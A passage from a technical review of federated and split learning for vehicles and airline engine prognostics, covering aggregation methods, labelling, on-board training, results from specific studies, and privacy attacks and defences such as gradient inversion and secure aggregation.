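In ordinary federated averaging, the server waits for the clients it has selected. One car with a slow computer can delay the whole round, and a car that drives out of coverage may never reply. The server therefore usually sets a deadline and averages the updates it has received by then.

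A deadline can bias the model. If the night car misses it, the shared parameter becomes 0.2 instead of 0.28, and the round includes no night data. Li and colleagues warn of this kind of bias when slow devices have distinctive data. Older cars in rural areas, for example, may have slower computers, worse coverage and more images of unlit roads. FedProx lets these cars return whatever training they have finished. The server can also invite 130 cars when it needs 100, but keeping the first 100 replies still favours fast cars with good connections.

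A device's availability for training can depend on the data it holds, even when all the hardware is identical. McMahan and colleagues note that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times. Similarly, a taxi that drives at night charges during the day, so a server that runs its training rounds overnight would miss its data.

Asynchronous aggregation removes the deadline. The server adds each client's result as soon as it arrives:

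new shared value = (1 − a) × old shared value + a × client's value

The server gives a smaller weight, a, to results based on older versions of the model. Suppose a is 0.5 for a result based on the current version, and for older results the server divides 0.5 by one plus the number of versions that have appeared since. If the shared value is 0.28 and a car using the current version returns 1.0, the new shared value is 0.64. If the car is six versions behind, a is about 0.07 and the new value is about 0.33.

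Asynchronous training keeps one slow car from holding up the others, but fast cars contribute more often and late results count for less, so the rural cars could lose influence again. Zhang's thesis, *Towards Real-World Federated Learning* (2022), applies asynchronous training to predicting a car's steering angle and compares several ways of arranging the servers.

### Averaging at the edge or between cars

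In hierarchical aggregation, an edge server averages the updates from nearby cars and sends one result to the cloud. If 100 cars each upload 200 megabytes, the edge server receives 20 gigabytes but forwards only 200 megabytes. Xiang and colleagues propose a system that aggregates the image-processing part of its model this way.

The edge server must also forward the number of examples so that the cloud can weight each region's average. If one region has 1,000 images and an average of 0.28, and another has 3,000 images and an average of 0.40, the cloud should calculate (1,000 × 0.28 + 3,000 × 0.40) ÷ 4,000 = 0.37, the same result as if every car had reported directly. If the edge servers run several rounds before contacting the cloud, the regions' models can drift apart just as individual cars' models do.

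If an edge server fails, the round loses only that server's region, but a central server failure stops training everywhere. Peer-to-peer aggregation has no central server, so each car exchanges models with its neighbours and averages those it receives, using a table of weights called a mixing matrix. The weights each car applies to the models add up to one, as do the weights that all cars apply to any one car's model.

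Four cars in a ring might start with parameter values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. In each exchange, every car replaces its value with the average of its own and its two neighbours' values. After one exchange, the values are 0.47, 0.20, 0.47 and 0.47. After a second, they are 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.47. The average across all four cars stays at 0.40, and their values gradually converge on it.

Exchanging models directly is much harder between moving cars. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 kilometres per hour and with a radio range of 300 metres, are in contact for about 22 seconds. To exchange 200-megabyte models in that time, they would need a combined data rate of nearly 150 megabits per second. Direct exchange is better suited to parked cars and airlines' data centres. Without a central server, there is also no obvious place to test the shared model before clients use it.

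### Split learning

Split learning trains a network divided as in split inference. The car sends the features for a batch of images, often with the correct answers, and the server calculates the error and adjusts the parameters of its layers. The server then returns the gradient at the split point, and the car uses this gradient to adjust the first layers.

Split learning requires less memory and computing power in the car because the car trains only part of the network. But the car has to exchange data for every batch, while in federated learning it can process thousands of images between exchanges. In the Luxembourg tests of split inference, the compressed features for one set of six images were about 1 megabit. At that size, one pass over 10,000 sets would upload about 1.3 gigabytes, and the gradients would add a similar download if they compressed equally well. A federated client would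 upload 200 megabytes whether it made one pass or ten. If the link fails, split learning stops at the next batch, but a federated client can finish its local training and upload the result later.

Xiang and colleagues also divide one model among several nearby vehicles. Each vehicle trains some of the layers and passes its results to the next, and the vehicles take turns in the first position so that all of them contribute data. When a vehicle drives away, the others have to reorganise. An edge server keeps a backup, and the system tries to predict how long each vehicle will stay. On a group of small Jetson computers, the system processed training data at 70 percent of the speed of centralised training.

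### Where the labels come from

To learn from an image, a detector usually needs a label with the correct answer, such as a box around each cyclist. Phones often get labels from ordinary use. When someone types a sentence, the phone can check its prediction of the next word against the word they type. McMahan and colleagues list such natural labels among the features of an ideal federated task.

Some driving tasks also provide training labels without manual annotation. A car that predicts where another vehicle will be in three seconds can check its prediction when that time has passed. A human driver's steering provides labels for a network that predicts steering angles, although the network will also learn the driver's bad habits. An airline's maintenance records can show which engine readings came before a fault.

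Object detection is much harder because nobody in the car labels the objects in its images, such as cyclists. Many of the studies that Chellapandi and colleagues list use public datasets whose images people have already labelled, such as nuScenes and a German collection of traffic signs. These experiments test how well clients can train together, but they skip labelling, which would be the hardest step in a real car.

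A car could label its images with its own detector, but the labels would repeat the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses a cyclist at night, the label marks the road as empty, and the network learns to miss similar cyclists. Lidar can sometimes correct the camera, and a later, closer view can show what a distant shape was. A large teacher model would produce better labels, but it may not fit in the car. Sending difficult images to human labellers would solve the problem for those images, but this would mean uploading data that federated learning is supposed to keep on board.

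### Training without disturbing the driving

Training needs more memory than inference. For the 50-million-parameter model, the parameters take up 200 megabytes and their gradients another 200. Adam, a common training method, stores two more numbers per parameter, which adds 400. That makes 800 megabytes, not counting the intermediate results for each image, which can take up much more. Xiang and colleagues put the memory needed by transformer-based driving models at over 16 gigabytes, while a vehicle may have less than 12 available. Adapters save most of the memory for gradients and for Adam, but the computer must still run the whole network and keep many of its intermediate results.

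On-board training is also slow. Xiang and colleagues cite research in which mobile devices trained compact models up to 160 times more slowly than servers with graphics processors. At that rate, an hour's work on a server would take nearly a week. Energy use depends on the computer. Eight hours of training on a 30-watt Jetson uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 1.4 kilometres, but a 500-watt driving computer would use 4 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 24 kilometres of range. This is a good reason to train while the car is charging, but the car has to store its recordings until then, so its software has to choose which scenes to save.

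A training job that shares a processor with the driving software could delay detections by taking up memory or heating the chip until it slows down. The simplest protection is to train only when the car is parked, or on a separate computer. Robotaxis have less parked time for training than private cars because they work for most of the day and need to charge quickly. Airlines can avoid the problem by copying flight data to their own data centres and training the model there once the plane has landed.

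Training should use a separate copy of the model, which can change with every batch while the driving software keeps using the last approved version. If the link fails during a download, the car only has to discard the incomplete file.

A car that spends a month without coverage ends up driving with a month-old model. The model still detects objects as well as it did when the car lost coverage, provided the roads and weather are similar. But the car misses any update that fixes a known fault, and other cars can't benefit from what it recorded until it reconnects.

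## Measured results for cars and aircraft engines

Federated training has two natural baselines. Comparing it with central training on all the clients' data shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving the data where it is, and comparing it with each client training alone shows whether clients gain from joining. Most driving studies use only one of these baselines or neither, so a high accuracy figure often means little by itself.

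### Object detection

Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, trained several versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, on three public collections of labelled driving images. They simulated four clients for KITTI and nuScenes and eight for BDD100K, training them one after another on a single H100 data-centre processor. The table gives the results for YOLOv8, the most accurate version. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

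| Training | KITTI | BDD100K | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 81.6 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| Federated averaging | 87.5 | 61.5 | 60.6 |
| FedProx | 87.9 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Asynchronous | 82.0 | 45.7 | 41.8 |

Federated averaging seems to beat central training, but it also trained for longer. The central model made 10 passes over the data, while each federated client made three passes in each of 10 rounds, or 30 in all. A test with a transformer-based detector had a similar imbalance, with 50 central passes against 90 federated ones. These results are good evidence that federated averaging can train a working detector on such data, but not that it would beat central training if both trained for equally long.

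The way the data were divided among clients also made training easier than it would be with a real fleet. Cherukuri and colleagues call the split non-IID, but their object counts show that the clients differed mainly in how much data they had. In BDD100K, the largest client had 130 pedestrians for every 1,000 cars and the smallest had 123. Because the clients had such similar mixtures of objects, there was little to cause client drift.

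Small shares of data lowered the score more. When the researchers divided KITTI evenly among 60 clients, the score was 69.7. It rose to 88.1 when they let the shares overlap so that each client had five times as much data. A real car might collect far more images than these clients had, but those images would need labels.

Because some clients will miss rounds, the study also tested leaving clients out. The largest BDD100K client held about half the labelled objects, and the next largest held about a quarter. The score was 58.6 without the largest client and 47.8 without both. Leaving out the two smallest clients, which together held less than 2 percent of the objects, gave 59.1, only 0.5 points higher than leaving out the largest. The study did not repeat its runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

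Lighting and weather had larger effects. When all its clients had daytime images, YOLOv8 scored 62.5 by day and 51.3 at night. With night-time clients, it scored 48.6 by day and 54.2 at night. In snow, a model trained on all kinds of weather scored 57.9, while one trained only on snow scored 63.6. Snow made up about 9 percent of the images, so it seems to have counted for little in the average, like the night car's data in the two-car example. In rain, however, the two kinds of training gave almost the same score.

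Cherukuri and colleagues did not model the network, but the traffic can be calculated from the size of the detector. Their version of YOLOv8 has 68 million parameters, or 273 megabytes at 32 bits each. Over ten rounds, each client would therefore upload 2.7 gigabytes and download the same amount. At 10 megabits per second, the uploads alone would take 36 minutes, more than twice the 16 minutes that the largest client spent training on the H100.

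### Traffic signs

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) studied clients that differed much more. They divided images of German and Belgian traffic signs among 20 simulated clients. In the most uneven setting, each client's images mostly showed a few kinds of sign. Two clients trained in each round.

The study compared plain federated averaging with FedLEx, a method that several of the same researchers proposed earlier. Before ordinary training, FedLEx clients measure how far each parameter moves when they train on their own data. The server averages these measurements, and the clients use the result to scale their later updates. In the most uneven setting, FedLEx was 18.66 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging on the German signs and 28.75 points more accurate on the Belgian ones.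 Both figures are averages over five runs, so they are more dependable than most results in this field.

The gain requires extra computing, because each client makes 150 passes over its data during the exploration phase. In a run of 100 rounds, the average client would join 10 and make five passes in each, so exploration would take three times as much training as the rest of the run. Plain averaging might also improve with some of that extra training. The study does not compare FedLEx with a centrally trained model or with clients training alone, so its results cannot show how much of the loss from uneven data FedLEx recovers.

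Data traffic was light because the neural network had only 1.7 million parameters, totaling 6.7 megabytes. Yuca and colleagues also measured the time and data exchange required for secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the servers that combine them. With three servers that follow the protocol, combining the updates took 20.5 seconds for two clients and 75.7 seconds for ten. Versions that protect against servers that break the protocol took between 25 minutes and 1 hour 44 minutes for two clients, and the slowest exchanged more than 285 gigabytes in preparation.

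The network only had to name signs in images already cropped around them. In *Argos*, Haji Seyed Hossein, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of finding signs in street scenes, with 76 kinds of sign and 20 cars simulated on one P100, an older graphics processor. They call the system decentralised, but the cars send their parameters to a central server, as in ordinary federated learning.

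After eight rounds, accuracy was about 55 percent when two of the 20 cars trained in each round and about 83 percent when all 20 did. A model would therefore be much less accurate in a fleet where most cars are usually busy or offline, although more rounds would probably make up some of the difference. Twenty rounds took more than 31,000 seconds, or about eight and a half hours.

The accuracy figures for Argos are hard to compare with others because it counts a sign as found if the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes is at least 10 percent of the area they cover together. A box of the right size could be off to one side by four-fifths of its width and still pass. Cherukuri and colleagues require 50 percent, which allows an error of a third of the width. The Argos paper also says that Argos matches or surpasses central training, but it reports no results for central training.

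### Training when the car has no labels

All these experiments started with images that people had already labelled. In *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, a master's thesis written with the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, Viala Bellander and Ghafir (2023) address the lack of labels in real cars, which they call the "labelling gap".

The task was to mark which pixels in a camera image show the road. Five simulated clients shared 100 labelled images, and each also had 1,000 unlabelled ones. When the model was at least 99 percent confident about an unlabelled image, the client used the model's prediction as the label. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and labelled road, converted from the thesis's error measure.

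| Training | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, all images labelled | 5,100 | 0 | 86.4% |
| Central, few labels | 100 | 5,000 | 84.9% |
| Federated, few labels | 100 | 5,000 | 84.4% |
| Labelled images only | 100 | 0 | 82.1% |

Keeping the images in the cars lowered the score by only half a percentage point compared with central training on the same data. Missing labels lowered it by three times as much. The last row is the closest to a client training alone, though a real client could also use its own unlabelled images.

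Marking the road in an image is an easy test for self-made labels because the road fills much of the picture and looks similar from one image to the next. The images were also only 160 pixels square, and every model had trouble with a distant left turn.

### Tests on vehicle-sized computers

A car has much less computing power than the H100. Training the YOLO detectors on 640 by 640 pixel images in batches of 32 required 23 to 30 gigabytes of memory, but a small Jetson Orin NX computer has only 16 gigabytes. With batches of four, YOLOv8 needed only about 8 gigabytes, even at 960 by 960 pixels, but training took about 40 percent longer than with batches of 32, and the BDD100K score fell from 66.7 to 62.9.

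In *iFLOW*, Wang, Yao and colleagues used laboratory Wi-Fi to connect three Orin NX boards, acting as clients, to a server. The boards trained three networks to detect objects, find lane markings and predict a driver's next manoeuvre. A large language model on a separate workstation chose which network each board should train next.

The boards trained without waiting for each other, and the first one finished its 30 passes in 1,043 seconds, compared with 1,764 and 1,900 seconds under two earlier methods that make clients wait. This approach could reduce accuracy. In the YOLOv8 tests, asynchronous training scored about 16 points lower than federated averaging on BDD100K, though those runs stopped after ten updates and may have needed longer.

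Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the error fell during training but did not report accuracy on new images. All three boards had the same data for each network, so the experiment did not test the effect of uneven data. The paper presents iFLOW as a system for cars with weak or lost connections and claims that it outperforms central training, but reports no experiment on either point. Its conclusion lists frequent disconnections among the problems still to solve.

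Xiang and colleagues tested a lost connection in FLAD, their system in which nearby vehicles each train part of one model. When a device dropped out, training resumed after 5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for a full restart. They ran the system on groups drawn from seven Jetson boards. Splitting a model across devices produces a lot of traffic. In one run of about 14.5 minutes, two boards each handled about 2.4 gigabytes, nearly as much as a YOLOv8 client would upload in ten rounds.

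The driving results for FLAD come from a separate experiment with 50 virtual vehicles, five of which trained in each round. Their data came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and the training ran on servers. Accuracy at recognising traffic lights rose from 79.9 to 92.66 percent. However, the network had already been trained centrally, and the federated stage added data from particular simulated towns. Xiang and colleagues credit the improvement to adaptation to those towns. Central training on the same extra data might have done as well.

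The complete system still drove poorly. Its best version scored 30.8 for route completion, where 100 means finishing every route. The paper reports an overall driving score of 30, but defines that score as route completion multiplied by an infraction score, which was 0.38. Multiplying the two averages gives about 12, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### How far these tests are from a real fleet

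No client in these driving studies was a car on a road.

| Study | Task | Clients | Compared with central training | Compared with a client alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherukuri and colleagues | Object detection | 4 or 8 simulated | Yes, with less central training | No |
| Yuca and colleagues | Naming traffic signs | 20 simulated | No | No |
| Haji Seyed Hossein and colleagues | Finding traffic signs | 20 simulated | No | No |
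| Viala Bellander and Ghafir | Marking the road | 5 simulated | Yes | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues | Three driving tasks | 3 boards on Wi-Fi | No | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Driving in a simulator | 50 simulated | No | No |

Researchers usually split a finished public dataset, with images from a few similar vehicles, among a small number of clients. This is a reasonable way to start testing a training method before using it on public roads, but it leaves out the variation in a fleet of 100,000 cars, which would have different cameras and collect different data from month to month.

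Relying on average accuracy is a bigger worry, because the rare cases matter most for safety. Cherukuri and colleagues removed wheelchair users, police vehicles and ambulances from nuScenes because there were too few examples to train on. An average can hide rare cases even when they stay in the test set. Suppose 2 percent of the pedestrians in a test are on unlit streets, and the old model found 80 percent of them but the new one finds only 40 percent. The share of all pedestrians found would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, and in a study without repeated runs, a drop that small would look like chance.

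A carmaker would need separate results for such cases to decide whether a federated model was good enough. It would also need to know whether the cars with unusual data benefited from taking part, which an average over all clients does not show.

### Predicting when an engine will fail

The best comparison comes from aviation. In *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many more flights an aircraft engine could make before it failed. An airline would use the prediction to plan engine inspections and replacements, not to control flight, so it could wait hours for an answer without affecting any aircraft in the air.

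Airlines are also better suited than cars to be clients in federated learning, because there are few of them, their computers are reliable, and they are reluctant to share data with each other. Each airline has very few useful examples, since airlines normally replace engines long before they fail and so never learn how many more flights those engines could have made.

The six airlines in the study were simulated. Each had one engine from N-CMAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated engines that run until they fail. Three other engines were used for testing. The network used 13 engine measurements, such as temperatures and fuel flow, and four flight conditions, such as altitude. The table gives the typical error, measured in flights and calculated so that large errors count more.

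| Training | Engine 11 | Engine 14 | Engine 15 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 6.3 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Federated | 6.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Alone, average of six airlines | 12.9 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Alone, best airline (D) | 6.8 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Alone, worst airline (A) | 22.9 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 22.1 |

Federated training closed about 60 percent of the gap between each airline training alone and central training. Five of the six airlines did better by joining. Airline D would have done better alone, but Landau and colleagues point out that an airline cannot know in advance which kinds of failure it will meet.

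They attribute Airline D's good result to the similarity between its engine and the test engines. This can only be part of the reason, because Airlines E and F also had engines with the same type of fault, used on long flights, and their errors were 17.3 and 15.2 flights. With only one engine per airline, chance has a large effect on the results.

The federated model did worst on engine 14, which made short flights, while all six training engines made long ones. The centrally trained model handled this difference much better. The error measure counts predictions ten flights too high and ten flights too low as equally wrong, though an airline would much rather replace an engine early than have it fail in service.

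The network takes up less than half a megabyte, so each airline would upload less than 50 megabytes even over 100 rounds, too little for traffic to matter much.

### Airlines with noisy data

An honest airline can still harm the shared model if its sensors are faulty. Landau and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the data of two of the six airlines. They then tried aggregation rules that depend on how well each airline's model performs.

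Under the more thorough rules, the server sends every airline's model to all the airlines, and each airline tests the models on flights it kept out of training. The server takes each model's median test error, so one or two bad test sets have little influence. It then either gives better models more weight or adopts the best one for that round. The table gives the error, in flights, for all three test engines. Slight noise was a tenth of each sensor's normal variation, and heavy noise was equal to it.

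| Aggregation | No added noise | Slight noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.9 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| More weight for better models | 10.1 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Best model only | 11.6 | 11.7 | 9.5 |

Plain averaging performed well with slight noise but did clearly worse with heavy noise, where both alternatives did better. Landau and colleagues argue that airlines with very noisy data are easier to detect, which would explain why the weighted rule improved as the noise grew. But adopting the best model gave a lower error with heavy noise than any method did with clean data. Noise is unlikely to have improved the model, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

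The new rules also give each airline its competitors' models, from which it could try to infer something about their data. The median stops working once half the airlines have noisy data. The method relies on airlines to report their test results truthfully, which an airline with a faulty sensor can still do but a saboteur would not.

### NVIDIA's training across borders

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* (2024) describes the clearest industrial example, a system that combines Chinese and American data. The system has only two clients, both data centres that hold recordings from test driving, and the server that connects them is in Japan.

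The main motive is legal, because China, the European Union and other places restrict sending personal data abroad, and street recordings contain faces and number plates. NVIDIA also wants a single model for all countries because separate national models would each need approval. The cars collect data in the usual way but do not take part in the training, and the recordings stay in the country where they were made.

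The system trains the model on one client at a time instead of using federated averaging. Each client trains the model and returns it to the server, which sends it to the next client. This avoids averaging two models that have moved in opposite directions, but the client that trained last may have more influence on the result. NVIDIA does not explain how it prevents this.

Its practical problems were ordinary. Changes to network settings at one data centre needed several approvals. A 200-megabyte model grew much larger in transit because it was unnecessarily converted to another format. Training could last for weeks, and jobs sometimes stopped for no apparent reason. Engineers traced these failures to network outages of 5 to 10 minutes and added a way to resume training afterwards, after which the unexplained failures ended.

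NVIDIA reports that the platform had been in production for more than a year, was used by about 30 data scientists, and had trained and released a dozen models. Most matched or outperformed locally trained models. In one example, a model trained only in the United States recognised a road sign as a whole, while the federated model also recognised the separate numbers on it, 80 and 12. The company gives no accuracy figures, and there is no centrally trained model to compare with because of legal restrictions on pooling the data. The account on NVIDIA's *NVFLARE* page is dated October 2024, so the system may have changed since.

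"In production" here refers to the training platform. NVIDIA does not say which cars, if any, drive with the resulting models.

### Carmakers

Carmakers are interested in federated learning. One iFLOW researcher works for Toyota, and two researchers on the 2026 traffic-sign study work for a Honda research institute. But none of the work described here shows a carmaker using federated learning in production to train a driving function, and Waymo and Tesla both describe training their models centrally.

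A plausible commercial reason is that a company that runs its own fleet can already upload the recordings it wants, label them and inspect them when a model goes wrong. Federated training would take away much of that control in return for access to data the company may not need. It is more attractive when the data belong to competitors, as with the airlines, or cannot legally leave a country.

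## What model updates and features reveal about the data

In federated learning, recordings stay in the car, but each client calculates its model update from them. In split inference, the car sends features calculated from what its cameras see at that moment. Whoever receives these updates or features can try to reconstruct the original data from them. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but the server normally decrypts everything it receives, so most research on such attacks treats the server's operator as the possible attacker.

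### Estimating an image from an update

In the simplest case, an image can be recovered exactly from its gradients. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds one more parameter, the bias. For a single image, the gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If an image has two pixels with values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the error signal is 0.5, the gradients are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.5. Dividing the first two by the third gives 0.8 and 0.3. If the update covers two images, their gradients add up, and the division gives a blend of both.

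Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, where this division does not work, so an attacker searches instead. The search starts from random noise. The attacker calculates the update that this noise would produce, compares it with the real one, adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The method is called gradient inversion, and its objective is:

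estimated image = the x that minimises D(g(x), g*) + λR(x)

Here g* is the observed update, g(x) is the update that a candidate image x would produce, and D measures the distance between them. R penalises unnatural-looking images, such as speckled ones, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The server can calculate g(x) because it sent out the model.

Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient inversion in 2019 on small, simple networks, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). In 2020, Geiping and colleagues added a penalty for speckle and recovered larger images from deeper networks. These early results made the method famous, but they relied on conditions that favored the attacker.

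### What an honest server can recover

An "honest but curious" server follows the training procedure but studies the updates it receives. Valadi and colleagues tested what such a server could learn from the updates of three object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR. They made the attack easy by using one image per update, one training step and known labels. With the detectors in training mode, the attack recovered only noise or faint patches of colour.

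They also tested whether improving the match would guide the search towards the true image. Starting from noise, they compared a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same size. In 88 to 97 percent of comparisons, at least one random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image did.

YOLOv8-nano leaked a faint but visible outline when the client trained it with fixed normalisation values, an unusual way to train it. Among image classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the update reduced that to noise. Valadi and colleagues tried only one target image per setting and gave the attacker no image generator, so their results suggest that recovering images from a detector is unlikely but do not rule it out.

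Larger batches and higher-resolution images make training images harder to reconstruct. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derive an upper limit on the reconstruction error with a term proportional to the square root of the batch size times the number of pixels. Going from 1 image to 64 multiplies that term by 8, and going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies it by 7. The proof assumes that the search problem is much smoother than it is for a deep network, but their experiments showed the same trend.

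Extra local training protects a client's data less when the attacker knows the training settings. Guo and colleagues attacked updates from clients that had made five passes over small photographs in batches of 16. They measured the structural similarity between the reconstructed and original images, where 1 means identical. The score was 0.13 when an attacker running the server treated the update as a single step, 0.35 when the attacker guessed the client's training settings, and 0.53 when the attacker knew them. They consider even 0.53 unsatisfactory for an attacker, but it is the relevant score because whoever runs a federated server usually chooses those settings.

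### Attackers with an image generator

An attacker who has images resembling the client's can reconstruct the client's images more clearly. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to clean up noisy reconstructions. It improved pictures recovered from an update computed from 256 images at 224 by 224 pixels, a batch size at which earlier attacks produced mostly noise. They attacked VGG-16, an older network design. The attacker needs similar images to train the diffusion model, and these are easy to find for street scenes because large driving datasets are public.

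Sending only adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that greatly reduce uploads, does not reliably prevent recovery either. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked vision transformers that clients trained with low-rank adapters. A transformer cuts an image into patches, and earlier attacks often recovered the patches in the wrong order. The researchers therefore had the server specify a model with extra trainable parameters for each patch's position. The table gives structural similarity to the original image.

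| Images | Images behind the update | Local steps | Standard model | Model with position parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 32 × 32 pixels | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Everyday objects, 32 × 32 pixels | 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Everyday objects, 32 × 32 pixels | 16 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Cars, 64 × 64 pixels | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Faces, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

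The attack recovered individual faces and cars from single images well enough to identify them. It was much weaker with 16 images and two training steps, which is still far less training than a car would normally do in a round. Badiya and colleagues call their server honest because it follows the agreed procedure, but the server also chose a design that makes the attack easier. The position parameters slightly improve the model's accuracy, so a client would have no obvious reason to object.

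An attack that reconstructs images from model updates can produce a realistic image that was not in the training data. When Guo and colleagues gave one generator-based attack random noise in place of the real update, it still produced plausible images of the right kind of object. An investigator using such a method on a car's update could therefore get a clear picture of a pedestrian the car never recorded.

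### A server that alters the model

A dishonest server can change the model to make training images easy to recover. The Robbing the Fed attack adds a layer at the start of the network that sorts images into bins, for example by brightness. If there are many more bins than images, most images end up alone in a bin, and the server can recover them exactly by simple division. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 1,000 bins, the attack recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size up to 64, and 61 of 64 at 224 by 224 pixels with the largest batch.

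A client can easily spot an extra layer. Newer attacks change only the parameters, which their inventors say makes them hard to notice. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) examined four of these attacks in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and found that clients could detect them all from improbable patterns in the parameters or unusual changes in the error and gradients during training. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that a client can run before it starts training.

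An airline could run such checks on its own computers. A private car runs whatever software its manufacturer installs, so if the manufacturer also operates the server, the owner has no independent check. The manufacturer could also change the software to upload the recordings.

### Testing whether a record was used

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. A simple version calculates:

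score = usual error of similar models that never saw the record − error of the model under test

If similar models have an error of 0.9 on a photograph and the shared model has an error of 0.2, the score is the difference, 0.7, and the photograph was probably in the training data. The attacker must already have the photograph or something very close to it. A positive result for the shared model shows only that some client had the photograph, but one for a single car's update could reveal that the car was on a particular street.

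A server can also infer general facts about a client. Yuca and colleagues simulated 120 clients and tried to guess which kind of traffic sign was most common in each client's data. They succeeded in 50 to 84 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing. Signs for animal crossings or schools give clues about where a car drives.

The attack used the squares of how far each parameter moved in training, which FedLEx clients send as extra measurements. An ordinary update contains those movements before squaring, so a server could probably run the same attack with plain federated averaging, although the study did not test this.

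### Reconstructing a scene from features

Features are an easier target than updates because each set comes from a single moment, with no other images mixed in. To attack split inference, someone runs their own pictures through the on-board layers and collects pairs of images x and features f. They then train a network G to reverse the process:

G = the network that minimises the average distance between G(f) and x

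In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) needed only 4,096 pairs and no knowledge of the on-board network's design. Their trained network rebuilds each new image in a single step, so it could keep up with a stream of features much more easily than a search that starts afresh for each image. An image classifier correctly named the main object in 71.3 percent of images rebuilt from an early layer of ResNet-50 and 36.8 percent of those rebuilt from a late one.

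This supports Noguchi and Azumi's assumption that a later split reveals less, though the tests used everyday photographs and Noguchi and Azumi used lidar. It also creates a conflict between privacy and speed, because the Luxembourg system splits its network early. Clipping and rounding the features removes some detail, but an attacker could train on features compressed the same way.

The features that cars share with each other can also reveal what their cameras recorded. In *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed camera images from the overhead feature maps that simulated cars exchange. The reconstructions showed the type and colour of nearby vehicles, which a criminal could use to track police cars. The researchers then trained a small network to alter the features to make it harder for a second network to reconstruct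 the images.

The disguise had almost no effect on the accuracy of the overhead map. Structural similarity fell only from 0.352 to 0.347, although other measures showed a clearer loss of image quality. Processing time rose from 159 to 174 milliseconds, a large increase relative to a 100-millisecond budget.

Another possible defence is to shuffle the features of a transformer's patches before sending them. *Position Matters* (2026) studies attacks by a cloud server that does not know the original order. Shuffling hides where each patch belongs but does not change its content.

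### Hiding updates in a sum

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so the server doesn't have to see each one. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only that sum. In the most common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose cars A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and −1. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on −13, and B and C on 27.

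| Car | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 40 − 13 | 32 |
| B | 2 − 40 + 27 | −11 |
| C | −1 + 13 − 27 | −15 |
| Sum | 5 + 2 − 1 | 6 |

Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel. Real systems draw masks from a huge range and let the totals wrap around like hours on a clock, so a single masked value reveals nothing.

If C loses its connection before sending, the server receives 32 and −11, which add up to 21 instead of 7. The extra 14 is left over from the masks that A and B shared with C. The clients therefore give each other pieces of their secret keys in advance, and if enough clients remain, they can help the server work out the missing client's masks. If too few remain, the round fails. Each client also adds a second, private mask, so that its update stays hidden even if it arrives after the server has removed the shared masks.

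The server's work grows quickly with the number of clients. If 100 of 1,000 cars drop out, the server has to recreate the mask each missing car shared with each of the 900 others. That is 90,000 masks, each containing 50 million numbers for a model with 50 million parameters. Pairing each car with only 100 others would cut this work by about nine-tenths.

In the three-server method that Yuca and colleagues tested, each car splits its update into three random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The method uses no pairwise masks, so there are none to remove when a car drops out, but the updates stay private only if the server operators do not pool the parts they receive. Yuca and colleagues did not measure the effect of cars dropping out.

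Even when each update is perfectly hidden, everyone can see the sum of the updates. A sum over 100 cars is well protected, because inverting it is about as hard as inverting a single update computed from 100 times as many images. With only two clients, as in NVIDIA's cross-border system, there is no such protection, because each client can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

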